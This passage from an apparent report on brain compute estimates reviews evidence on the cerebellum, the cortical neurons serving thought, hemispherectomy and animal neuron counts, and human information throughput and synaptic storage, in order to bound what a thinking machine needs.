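Much evidence suggests that the cerebellum does more than help with movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues describe loops that connect it with the entire cortex, with heavy input from the prefrontal region, which is important in planning and decisions. Across mammals, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every neuron in the cortex, which suggests that the two evolved to work together. The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* covers predictions about reward and other matters besides movement.

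Patients provide more direct evidence. In 1998 the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann and the psychologist Janet Sherman described people with damage confined to the cerebellum who had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning and finding words.

Byrnes's theory is consistent with all of this because it isn't limited to movement. The cortex also sends signals to other parts of itself, and the cerebellum could speed those up in the same way. The cerebellum would then contribute to language and thought in people but still be unnecessary in a fast machine. How much it matters to an estimate of computing power depends on whether it computes something the cortex could not or only delivers the cortex's results sooner.

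The anatomy slightly favours the view that the cerebellum does a single job. According to the review, its structure is strikingly uniform. It therefore probably performs much the same operation on whatever signals it receives. It could be making predictions to compensate for a slow cortex, or helping the cortex learn, for instance by working out which earlier signal caused a later mistake. If it helps the cortex learn, a machine would need a substitute for it even if the machine's wires were fast.

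#### People born without one

A very few people are born with no cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. In 2015, doctors in China described one of them in the journal *Brain*, a 24-year-old woman who had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked unaided until she was seven. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words somewhat, but she understood language, was married and had a daughter.

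Her case shows that ordinary thought and language don't need the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons. It is harder to say what she had lost. If the cerebellum only speeds up signals, people without one should be slow and clumsy but keep their underlying abilities, which is roughly what the doctors saw. Her late start in walking and talking fits the learning theory at least as well. Because her brain developed without a cerebellum, other regions may have taken over part of its work. That could explain why adults who suffer damage to a normal cerebellum sometimes have clearer problems with thinking than she did.

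Living an ordinary life is also an easier test than this report's standard, which includes reviewing a paper for *Nature*. The case therefore shows that a person can think without a cerebellum, but not that they can do everything as well as someone with an intact brain.

#### The elephant

The elephant is the opposite case, with an enormous cerebellum and a modest cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 257 billion neurons in the brain they dissolved, three times the human average. The cerebellum had 251 billion, or 97.5%, and the cortex only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human figure. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls that she had predicted 3 billion for the cortex and 21 billion for the cerebellum.

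Herculano-Houzel had proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. If a cerebellar neuron counted as much as a cortical one, elephants should be far more capable than people. The 2014 paper concludes that the number of neurons in the cortex better fits the difference in cognitive ability between the two species.

The elephant result is weaker evidence against the human cerebellum playing a part in thought. The elephant has 45 cerebellar neurons for every cortical neuron, more than ten times the usual ratio of 4.2. At the usual ratio, it would have only about 24 billion cerebellar neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the additional neurons process signals from outside the cortex, probably from the trunk and from the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. Humans have the usual ratio, so almost all of the human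 cerebellum could be working with the cortex.

Byrnes's theory fits the elephant reasonably well, since signals take longer to travel through a large body and a trunk needs precise control. But nerve length can't be the whole explanation, because small echolocating bats also have relatively large cerebellums, and their nerves are very short. Their flight and hearing may require such exact timing that even a short delay matters, though that would make the theory harder to test by comparing animals of different sizes.

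The elephant's small number of cortical neurons does not show that its cortex has fewer synapses than ours, because Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted cells, not synapses. Its cortical neurons are far larger than those of most other mammals, and larger neurons may have more synapses. Its cortical grey matter weighs about 1,430 grams, which makes its volume some 2.7 times what Walløe and colleagues measured in men. At that volume, it would have as many synapses as a human cortex if their density were only 37% of ours.

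The dispute matters much less for an estimate based on synapses, because the cerebellum contains only about a tenth of them under the working values.

### Vision, movement and planning in the cortex

The cortex has most of the brain's synapses, so how it is divided among functions matters more to an estimate that starts from synapses. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, 2013) measured how cortical neurons are distributed from front to back. The team cut the right half of a 65-year-old woman's cortex into 101 slices, separated the grey matter from the white, dissolved the pieces and counted the nuclei. Some tissue stuck to the blade, which made the total too low, but each slice's share of the neurons should be about right if every slice lost a similar proportion.

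The last column below applies their shares to a cortex of 16 billion neurons.

| Region, as Ribeiro and colleagues divided it | Share of neurons | Share of grey matter | Neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal | 7.6% | 10.0% | 1.2 |
| "Dorsal", between the prefrontal and parietal regions | 27.1% | 32.9% | 4.3 |
| Temporal | 11.8% | 14.0% | 1.9 |
| Insula, a fold hidden deep in the side of the brain | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.2 |
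| "Parietal" | 19.1% | 18.7% | 3.1 |
| "Occipital" | 33.3% | 22.9% | 5.3 |

Vision takes the largest identifiable share. The cortex at the back of the brain is mainly visual, and its neurons are packed unusually densely. In this brain, the primary visual area, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, had about 58,000 neurons per milligram, compared with 18,000 in the prefrontal region.

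Vision probably accounts for less than a third of cortical neurons, though. Ribeiro and colleagues set the border of their "occipital" region where the relation between neurons and volume changed, rather than at an anatomical landmark. The region covers the last 29 slices, which include some cortex that other anatomists would assign elsewhere. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues put the occipital lobe's share of cortical neurons at 22%. Byrnes puts visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex, which is closer to its likely share of synapses, because the number of synapses tracks volume more closely than neuron count.

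The slices do not separate the motor areas from their neighbours. Most of the motor areas should fall within the "dorsal" region, which has 27% of cortical neurons. That region should also include the areas for touch and a large part of the frontal lobe that handles neither movement nor touch, so movement and touch together take only part of the 27%.

The prefrontal region's 1.2 billion neurons are surprisingly few for a region so closely associated with intelligence, but the count depends heavily on where the region's boundary is drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues counted only neurons in the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. A century earlier, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann assigned 29% of the human cortex to the prefrontal region. An area that large would have about 3.5 billion neurons at the density Ribeiro and colleagues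 found.

Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* describes a later study, also directed by Herculano-Houzel, which found that humans and other primates have the same proportion of neurons in the prefrontal region. An unusually large prefrontal share therefore doesn't explain human abilities. Humans have more prefrontal neurons than chimpanzees because the whole human cortex has more neurons, 16 billion compared with six or seven billion.

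Other evidence points to a wider set of regions. According to BrainFacts' *Brain Evolution*, the association areas of the cortex grew most in human evolution, while the motor and visual areas grew less. Association areas combine information from other regions and take part in planning and abstract thought.

### When reasoning uses sensory and motor areas

Dividing the cortex in this way assumes that each area does only one kind of work. But people often picture a scene to answer a question about it, or imagine an action before taking it, and both use some of the same areas as seeing and moving. If reasoning regularly relies on those areas, subtracting them leaves out part of what makes reasoning possible.

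The cells don't clearly distinguish the parts of the brain that think from those that serve the body, the senses and movement. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same relation between volume and number of neurons everywhere outside the occipital region, including in the prefrontal cortex. Deaner's group found that the size of the whole brain predicted primates' cognitive scores as well as the size of the neocortex did, which we would not expect if only a small specialised part did the thinking.

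Visual cortex can take on language work when it receives no signals from the eyes. In 2004 Amir Amedi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of the brain while people thought of verbs to go with nouns. The pulses caused more mistakes in people who had been blind from an early age, but not in sighted people. Sighted people therefore didn't need visual cortex for that task, and people who have never seen anything still reason well. Thought doesn't seem to depend on visual processing, even if many people use imagery when they can.

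A machine that needed something like imagery might need fewer connections for it than the brain does. Byrnes points out that the primary visual cortex has many small patches, each covering a tiny part of the visual field, and that each patch probably has to learn separately to detect features such as edges. An artificial network can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere in an image. This greatly reduces storage but reduces the number of operations by a smaller proportion, because the network still has to apply the detector at every position.

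The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the sensory and motor areas as irrelevant to thought, but it doesn't show that a thinking machine needs all of their synapses.

### Three definitions of the tissue that serves thought

A narrow definition includes only the prefrontal cortex, as Ribeiro and colleagues delimited it. A middle definition includes the association cortex. To estimate that, take away the whole "occipital" region and, as an assumption, half of the "dorsal" region for movement and touch:

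neurons: 100% − 33.3% − 13.5% ≈ 53% of 16 billion ≈ 8.5 billion

synapses: 100% − 22.9% − 16.5% ≈ 61% of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴.

The synapse calculation uses shares of grey matter, so it assumes that synapses are equally dense throughout the cortex. A broad definition includes the entire cortex and the cerebellum. The table also gives figures for the cortex alone, because including the cerebellum changes the neuron count so much.

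| Definition | Neurons (billions) | Share of brain | Synapses (× 10¹⁴) | Share of brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: prefrontal cortex | 1.2 | 1.4% | 0.15 | 8% |
| Middle: association cortex | 8.5 | 10% | 0.9 | 45% |
| Broad, without the cerebellum | 16 | 19% | 1.5 | 75% |
| Broad, with the cerebellum | 85 | 99% | 1.7 | 85% |

The narrow definition leaves out too much of what this report counts as thought, because language also depends on areas in the temporal and parietal lobes. The middle definition is the most reasonable, though its border is partly a guess and it leaves out the thalamus and striatum. It assigns a little under half of the brain's synapses to thought. This is close to Byrnes's rough guess that irrelevant processing, such as smell, accounts for perhaps a factor of two.

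The broad definition includes seventy times as many neurons and eleven times as many synapses as the narrow one. It includes only 1.9 times as many synapses as the middle definition. If the available compute doubled every year, that 1.9-fold difference would move a forecast by about eleven months.

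## What small brains and damaged brains show

Dividing the brain by function identifies the tissue that takes part in thought, but thought might manage with less of it. People who lack part of the cortex, and animals that never had much, allow a more direct test. The argument from such cases has three premises:

1. A person or animal has far fewer cortical neurons than an average human adult.
2. That person or animal thinks well.
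3. A machine could use its units at least as well as that brain uses its neurons.

If all three hold for even one case, a machine doesn't need a counterpart for every neuron in an average human cortex.

Poor results are much weaker evidence, because a child who scores badly after losing half the cortex has usually had years of seizures as well, and the illness rather than the missing cortex may have caused the harm. The best outcomes are therefore the strongest evidence. People also tend to retell and exaggerate them, so it matters how common they are and how well researchers measured them.

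### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons treat some severe childhood epilepsies by removing one hemisphere of the brain or disconnecting it from the rest. Either operation, usually called a hemispherectomy, leaves the child with half a working cortex, or about 8 billion neurons if a whole cortex has 16 billion.

Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, tested patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital an average of 5.4 years after surgery. The patients' average IQ depended mainly on their disease. The general population averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. The 37 patients with Rasmussen syndrome, an inflammation that typically attacks one hemisphere of a previously healthy child, averaged 72.8. The seven with strokes or malformed blood vessels averaged 78.3, and the 27 whose cortex had formed abnormally before birth averaged 37.0.

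The scores were mostly low before surgery too. Of the 53 patients tested both before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points, 11 fell by more and eight rose by more. In the Rasmussen group, the average fell from 80.5 to 75.7. The disease had already damaged the hemisphere that the surgeons removed, so this drop doesn't show the effect of losing a healthy one.

Other hospitals have reported similar results. Shurtleff, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Pediatric hemispherectomy outcome*, followed 71 patients in Seattle and found exceptionally low median intelligence scores before and after surgery. Of the 66 they could compare, 50 were stable, five improved and 11 declined. The outlook is worst for hemimegalencephaly, in which one hemisphere grows abnormally large before birth. *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* cites earlier series in which 70%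 to 92% of patients had a moderate or severe intellectual disability. The remaining hemisphere may also be abnormal in these children, so their scores don't reliably show what a healthy hemisphere can do.

A fairer test would leave those children out, as Paul (2026) did in *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy*, a study of 35 people aged 9 to 41. The study excluded anyone with a major malformation in the remaining hemisphere, anyone whose development was delayed before the seizures began, and anyone who couldn't speak. IQs ranged from 42 to 98, so even in this favourable group the highest score was just under the population average. The mean was 80.9 for people who had lost the right hemisphere and 63.1 for those who had lost the left.

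Some patients do well in education. Fourteen of the 71 in the Johns Hopkins series attended ordinary schools without extra help. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy*, a report on a series of disconnection operations, describes two patients who finished university and hold driving licences. Six others in the same series (26%) had serious cognitive impairments. The surgeons had no test scores for any of their patients.

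Claims that language fully recovers need similar care. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, describe six children in Paris who had their left hemisphere surgically disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension became normal over the next three to eight years, but they still had trouble judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis*, a review that appears to describe the same six children, counts any verbal IQ above 70 as normal, and only about one person in 44 scores below that.

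So about 8 billion cortical neurons can be enough for conversation, schooling and, in a few people, roughly average intelligence. None of these studies tested anything as hard as reviewing a paper for *Nature*.

### EG's missing temporal lobe

A woman known as EG grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke in infancy. Most people depend heavily on that lobe for language. EG has an advanced professional degree, and she performed in the normal range when Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested her language for a study published in 2022.

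Brain scans showed a complete language network in her right hemisphere, much like the one other people have in the left. Her left frontal lobe didn't respond to language, although it was intact and responded to other demanding tasks. Tuckute's team concluded that the frontal language areas probably need the temporal ones to develop.

One temporal lobe has about 1.75 billion neurons, or 11% of the cortex's total, so EG, who is missing one, should have some 14 billion left. Her case is good evidence that language doesn't need one particular piece of cortex, but weak evidence about how many neurons it needs, because she still has nearly all of the usual number.

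### A man with a very thin cortex

In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described, in *The Lancet*, a 44-year-old French civil servant who had come to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. As a baby he had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the cavities inside the brain, and doctors put in a tube to drain it. Scans now showed that the cavities were enormous and the brain was reduced to a sheet against the inside of the skull. He had an IQ of 75, held a job, and was married with two children.

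Nobody counted this man's neurons, and a scan shows only the shape and volume of tissue, so his case doesn't establish that he lived normally with almost no brain, as people often claim. When fluid builds up slowly, it pushes the brain outwards. The white matter thins as its fibres stretch, the folds of the cortex flatten, and tissue loses some of the fluid between its cells. The cell bodies in the cortex can survive this. Hydrocephalus can also kill neurons, but the scan doesn't show how many he had lost.

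A thin layer around the outside of the brain also holds more than it seems to. A sphere 14 centimetres across has roughly the volume of a man's brain. A shell just one centimetre thick inside its surface has a volume of

(4/3) × π × (7³ − 6³) ≈ 530 cubic centimetres,

which is slightly more than the 514 cubic centimetres of neocortical grey matter that Walløe and colleagues measured in men. A real brain isn't a sphere, and the man's sheet of tissue included white matter. Still, the picture on the scan is compatible with a large part of the normal number of cortical neurons.

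The case therefore doesn't show that neurons were missing, and an IQ of 75 is well below average anyway. A more striking story, about a mathematics student with hydrocephalus and an IQ of 126, comes from the paediatrician John Lorber and became famous through a 1980 news article in *Science*. Without published scans and measurements, it is weak evidence.

### Brain size and test scores in healthy people

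Healthy people differ a good deal in brain size, and people with larger brains do slightly better on cognitive tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Simon Cox and colleagues used the same source but combined several tests into one general score, and found a correlation of 0.28.

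Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for:

0.19² ≈ 4%, 0.24² ≈ 6%, 0.28² ≈ 8%.

More than nine-tenths of the variation in test scores therefore has no simple relation to brain volume. At a correlation of 0.24, a brain one standard deviation larger than average predicts an IQ about 3.6 points above average. Brain size may not cause all of that difference, since childhood health and nutrition could affect both brain size and IQ.

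Volume is also an unreliable guide to the number of neurons. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, dissolved the brains of eight carnivore species. They found 251 million cortical neurons in a brown bear and 250 million in a cat, though the bear's cortex weighed nine times as much. People differ from one another far less than that, but brain weight was also a poor guide to neuron count in the five women Andrade-Moraes and colleagues studied.

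Neuron counts vary widely among people who lived ordinary lives. The lowest count in the Danish study was 14.7 billion neocortical neurons, about 70% of the average. That person presumably managed well enough, but no test scores accompany the counts.

### Crows, parrots and apes

Some birds do remarkably well with very small brains, partly because they pack their neurons tightly. Parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, according to Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*. Most of the neurons relevant to thought are in the pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cortex. Olkowicz, Němec and colleagues (2016) counted 1.2 billion neurons in the raven's pallium.

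In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath showed that ravens would pass up a small reward and choose a tool they could use to get a better one, even after a delay of 17 hours. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens tests designed for primates, covering quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. By four months of age the birds did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them, though not on spatial tasks. A grey parrot called Griffin remembered which coloured object was under which moving cup better than young children did, and at least as well as Harvard students on most trials.

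Most of the mammal counts below come from *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), and the bird counts come from Olkowicz's team.

| Species | Neurons in cortex or pallium (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grey parrot | 0.85 | count |
| Raven | 1.2 | count |
| Rhesus monkey | 1.7 | count |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 1.9 | count |
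| Minke whale | 3.2 | count, one animal |
| African elephant | 5.6 | count, one animal |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 | estimate from counts |
| Gorilla, orangutan | 8–9 | estimate |
| Human with one hemisphere | 8 | half of 16 |
| Human | 16 | count, four men |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.5 or 37 | disputed |

A person with one hemisphere has about as many cortical neurons as a gorilla but can talk, so neuron count doesn't explain the difference. It could come from the human genes that guide the remaining cortex's development, or from years of learning from other people.

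Learning seems to matter a lot. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did far better on social tasks, such as copying a solution they had been shown, but no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about objects, quantities and causes. A toddler already has roughly an adult's number of neurons, so the gap that later appears between humans and chimpanzees in such reasoning must come largely from development and teaching.

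### How many neurons a whale has

Whales would be the clearest evidence that having many neurons isn't enough, if one count is right. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate an average of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons in ten long-finned pilot whales, a large species of dolphin. That is more than twice the human figure of 16 billion. They concluded that the number of neurons cannot explain why people are cleverer. In *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) later reported that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal.

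Herculano-Houzel's group doubted this. Whales are close relatives of hoofed mammals, whose large brains have surprisingly few cortical neurons, and the group had predicted the same of whales. To test this, Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues dissolved the right half of a minke whale's brain. They estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, close to the prediction and a quarter of the 12.8 billion that an earlier stereological study had found in the species. Applying their formula for hoofed mammals to the average brain weight in Mortensen's sample gives about 3.5 billion neurons for the pilot whale, less than a tenth of the published count.

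Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues attribute the high figures to sparse sampling. They calculate that the average counting box in the earlier minke study contained less than one neuron. They also object that Ridgway's team averaged the densities of the cortical layers without allowing for the unusual thickness of the outermost layer, which has very few neurons.

The complaint about sampling doesn't fully explain the pilot whale result. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each one represented nearly 190 million others. But the size of their counting boxes and the density they report imply almost three neurons per box. If the boxes were placed at random, a count of 198 has a sampling error of around 7%, and averaging ten animals reduces it further. Random error that small can't explain the gap between estimates of 3.5 billion and 37 billion neurons. Either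 one of the methods has a systematic error or the two species really differ.

The new count also has weaknesses, because it comes from one minke whale and the figure for pilot whales is only a prediction. Still, it shows that the high whale counts are too doubtful to use as a counterexample. Settling the matter would require dissolving a pilot whale brain and counting its neurons.

### The dispute over neuron counts

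The whale counts are part of a wider argument about whether an animal's number of cortical neurons predicts its cognitive ability. Herculano-Houzel's group considers the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium, particularly in the association areas, the strongest known anatomical correlate of it. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel applied the idea to dinosaurs and suggested that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had enough neurons to think somewhat like a monkey.

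A team led by the zoologist Kai Caspar objected in 2024. Jensen and colleagues replied in 2025 that nobody can estimate dinosaur neuron counts reliably, but that in living birds and mammals the count is still the best available brain-based predictor. Caspar's team answered that December in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. They accept that neuron counts matter but consider the relationship too noisy to infer behaviour from. They also point out that none of the 16 papers Jensen's team cites for a close link had used neuron counts directly, and that most had emphasised relative brain size.

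Caspar's team knew of only one study that combined measured neuron counts with statistics that account for shared ancestry. It found that both absolute and relative numbers of neurons predicted how often bird species invent new ways of feeding. This gives some support to Herculano-Houzel's view, but only for one ability in one class of animals.

Body size complicates the comparison in birds as it does in primates. It explains 60% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across birds, and about 88% among parrots and songbirds, so part of a high count may reflect a large body.

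On the other side, Caspar's team withdrew one of its arguments after the minke whale count. It had cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than people but no greater intelligence.

Comparing members of one species avoids some of these problems. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains over five generations, and the large-brained fish did better at mazes, telling quantities apart and reversing what they had learned. Marhounová and colleagues then counted the neurons in 53 females from these lines and found that the large-brained fish had 15.4% heavier brains with 11.9% more neurons. Breeding could have changed other features of the brain, but these studies are closer to an experiment than any comparison between species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* cites a study of laboratory mice that found no such benefit, and work on people that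 found a moderate effect that differed between men and women.

Neuron counts alone don't easily explain how well bears solve problems. In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo carnivores a box with food inside, and bears were the most successful at opening it. Yet the only brown bear whose neurons have been counted had no more in its cortex than a cat. Strong paws may have helped bears open the box, and the one bear counted may not be typical.

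The evidence supports a loose relationship between neuron count and the capacity for thought. More neurons probably help, all else being equal, but species differ too much in other ways for neuron count to serve as a threshold for thought.

### Reorganisation and wiring

A common objection to evidence from children with brain damage is that young brains reorganise, so the remaining tissue takes over work it would not normally do. An adult who loses the left hemisphere usually loses most language with it, so an adult brain can't simply do without half its neurons. But a child who loses that hemisphere ends up speaking with the same reduced number, so the adult's loss doesn't show that language needs the missing half. In this respect, a small machine trained from scratch is more like the child than the adult.

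In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere as children. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks, including those for vision, movement and attention, and the links between these networks were stronger than normal. The brain seems to keep its usual organization even with less tissue.

But reorganisation has limits. A stroke around the time of birth leaves a child's brain the most time to adapt, yet *School-age outcomes of children after perinatal brain injury*, which pools five studies, found that the IQs of such children at ages 7 to 13 were about 24 points lower than those of other children. Shurtleff and colleagues found no link between age at surgery and later scores, and in Paul's group, those whose seizures began earlier were more impaired. Damage and seizures do harm beyond the loss of neurons, so we can't infer from these results how well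 a healthy brain with half the neurons would work. The results are still evidence against the idea that a young brain can make up for any loss.

The main difficulty with the animal evidence is that the tests don't cover abilities such as following an argument, writing a page or learning algebra. Tests given to both apes and ravens have to be simple enough for both. They show that one or two billion neurons are enough for some planning and causal reasoning, but not whether the same number could support language and science.

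Wiring may matter more than the number of neurons in any of these comparisons. According to Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues, a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter, less branched dendrites and fewer spines than a giraffe's, so each one probably receives less information. Birds' neurons are tightly packed, which shortens the distances signals travel. If neurons differ this much, equal counts don't mean equal capacity. The number of synapses may be a better measure, but nobody has that figure for most of these species.

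### The range that the cases support

The lowest figure with real support from human evidence is about 8 billion cortical neurons, based on people who have had a hemispherectomy. Published counts for the whole cortex vary, so half the cortex could contain anywhere from 5 to 11.5 billion. Excluding the remaining hemisphere's sensory and motor areas, using the earlier proportions for association cortex, would reduce the 8 billion to about 4 billion. That estimate is too speculative to rely on because those areas may have taken on other functions.

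A healthy adult has about 16 billion cortical neurons on average, the only number known to be enough to fully meet the standard of ordinary adult work. People with one hemisphere make it plausible that considerably fewer are enough, but even the best results among them reach only average intelligence. The cases therefore support a range of about 8 to 16 billion cortical neurons.

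## How much information thought stores and handles

Neuron counts measure how much tissue a thinking brain has, but not how much information that tissue holds or processes. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three such answers, or three bits, and identifying one of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits.

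Bits can measure three different quantities in the brain. Storage capacity is the number of bits the synapses could hold if each one's strength could vary independently. Content is the information a person has learned, which may take up only a small part of that capacity. Throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person turns information into behaviour.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate human throughput at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to be worth five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries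 only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the copy. Typists also rely on the text being predictable, and they slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Solving it took only slightly longer. Memory champions have memorised the order of a pack of cards at 17.7 bits per second and strings of binary digits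 at 4.9. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that the fingers or the voice can't be a tight bottleneck, because these rates are similar.

Some tasks give higher figures. Reading runs at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39, though the speech figure still includes some of the redundancy in language. *The restless brain* cites estimates of up to 100 bits per second for conscious awareness. But even a tenfold error in these figures would be small compared with the gap between them and the rate at which the senses take in information. A single cone, a colour-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, which together can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the typist's output.

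### The inner brain and its billion neurons

Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain works in two modes. The "outer" brain deals with the senses and movement, and handles huge amounts of information in parallel. The "inner" brain receives a small selection of that information, combines it with goals and memories, and decides what to do next.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" can explain why the outer brain needs so many neurons. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules of some 100,000 neurons each, and every module analyses its own small patch of the scene. The paper finds no similar explanation for the inner brain, though the prefrontal cortex, its main example, has about a billion neurons. A typical cortical neuron fires a few times a second and transmits about two bits per spike, so one neuron can carry roughly as much information per second as a person's entire behaviour.

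Much smaller systems also make decisions. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how macaques judge simple stimuli. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, yet it can steer through the air, follow smells, court and fight. The human prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies.

Zheng and Meister reject one possible explanation, that neurons are unreliable and the brain therefore needs many copies of each. A single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a blind patch, which shouldn't happen if other neurons duplicated the lost ones.

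The inner brain also seems to do only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister tentatively suggest that the brain needs the neurons to switch between tasks. A driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, and with each glance the brain must select different sensory information and use it differently. Making a cup of tea involves about 45 brief subtasks. The prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each for one kind of subtask, and researchers would miss them if they only trained an animal to repeat the same choice. Zheng and Meister call this idea very speculative.

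### A short answer can take a lot of computing

A brain may be doing a lot of computation even if its output rate is low. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about five bits at most. A program that picks moves at random does almost no computation to produce those five bits, while a strong program may do billions of operations.

The same is true of intellectual work. A review of a scientific paper might be a thousand words long, or about 5,000 bits by Shannon's estimate. A reviewer who takes ten hours to write it produces 0.14 bits per second, about a seventieth of the typist's rate. Reviewing takes more thought than copying, so throughput can't measure how much thinking someone does.

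Zheng and Meister's own comparison with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, illustrates this. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so each answer carries about 10 bits. They point out that it has only 650,000 artificial neurons, as many as a few square millimetres of cortex. But it does more than a billion operations per image. Likewise, Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain is compatible with an output of 10 bits per second. It would mean that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations per bit of output.

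Their question about the prefrontal cortex still stands, because nobody can say what all those neurons compute. But the small systems they cite do much easier tasks, such as judging which of two simple signals is stronger rather than whether an argument is sound. The comparison shows that choosing between options can take little computation, but it leaves open how much is needed to work out which option is best.

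In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, Jiang (2026) argues that the 10 bits measure only how fast people update their high-level goals. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn a few times a second. The count excludes gripping the cube, coordinating the muscles and correcting by touch, which all serve that decision. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans that never shows in behaviour.

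The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski criticised the limit of 10 bits per second in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the nervous system's neurons. This is a good objection to using the figure for the whole brain, but it matters less for a machine that only has to think.

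Zheng and Meister had already discussed unconscious processing in their paper as a way for information to enter the brain, but not as a way to control movement. So their reply matters mainly for estimates of how much people learn.

### How much the synapses could hold

Estimating the brain's storage capacity requires a figure for how many bits one synapse can store. The best-known figure, 4.7 bits, comes from a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues, who used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a few places, one axon had formed two synapses with the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair had received the same spikes and were on the same receiving cell, so they should have ended up equally strong. Size is a good guide to a synapse's strength, so any difference in size between the two would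 show how imprecisely the brain sets that strength.

The paired synapses were nearly the same size. From that small difference and the full range of sizes in the block, Bartol's team calculated that a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable strengths. Since log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7, the capacity of 10¹⁴ synapses is

10¹⁴ × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits,

or about 59 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a byte is eight bits). The working value of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain would double this. The study found only a handful of pairs, all in a rat, so 4.7 is a rough figure for people.

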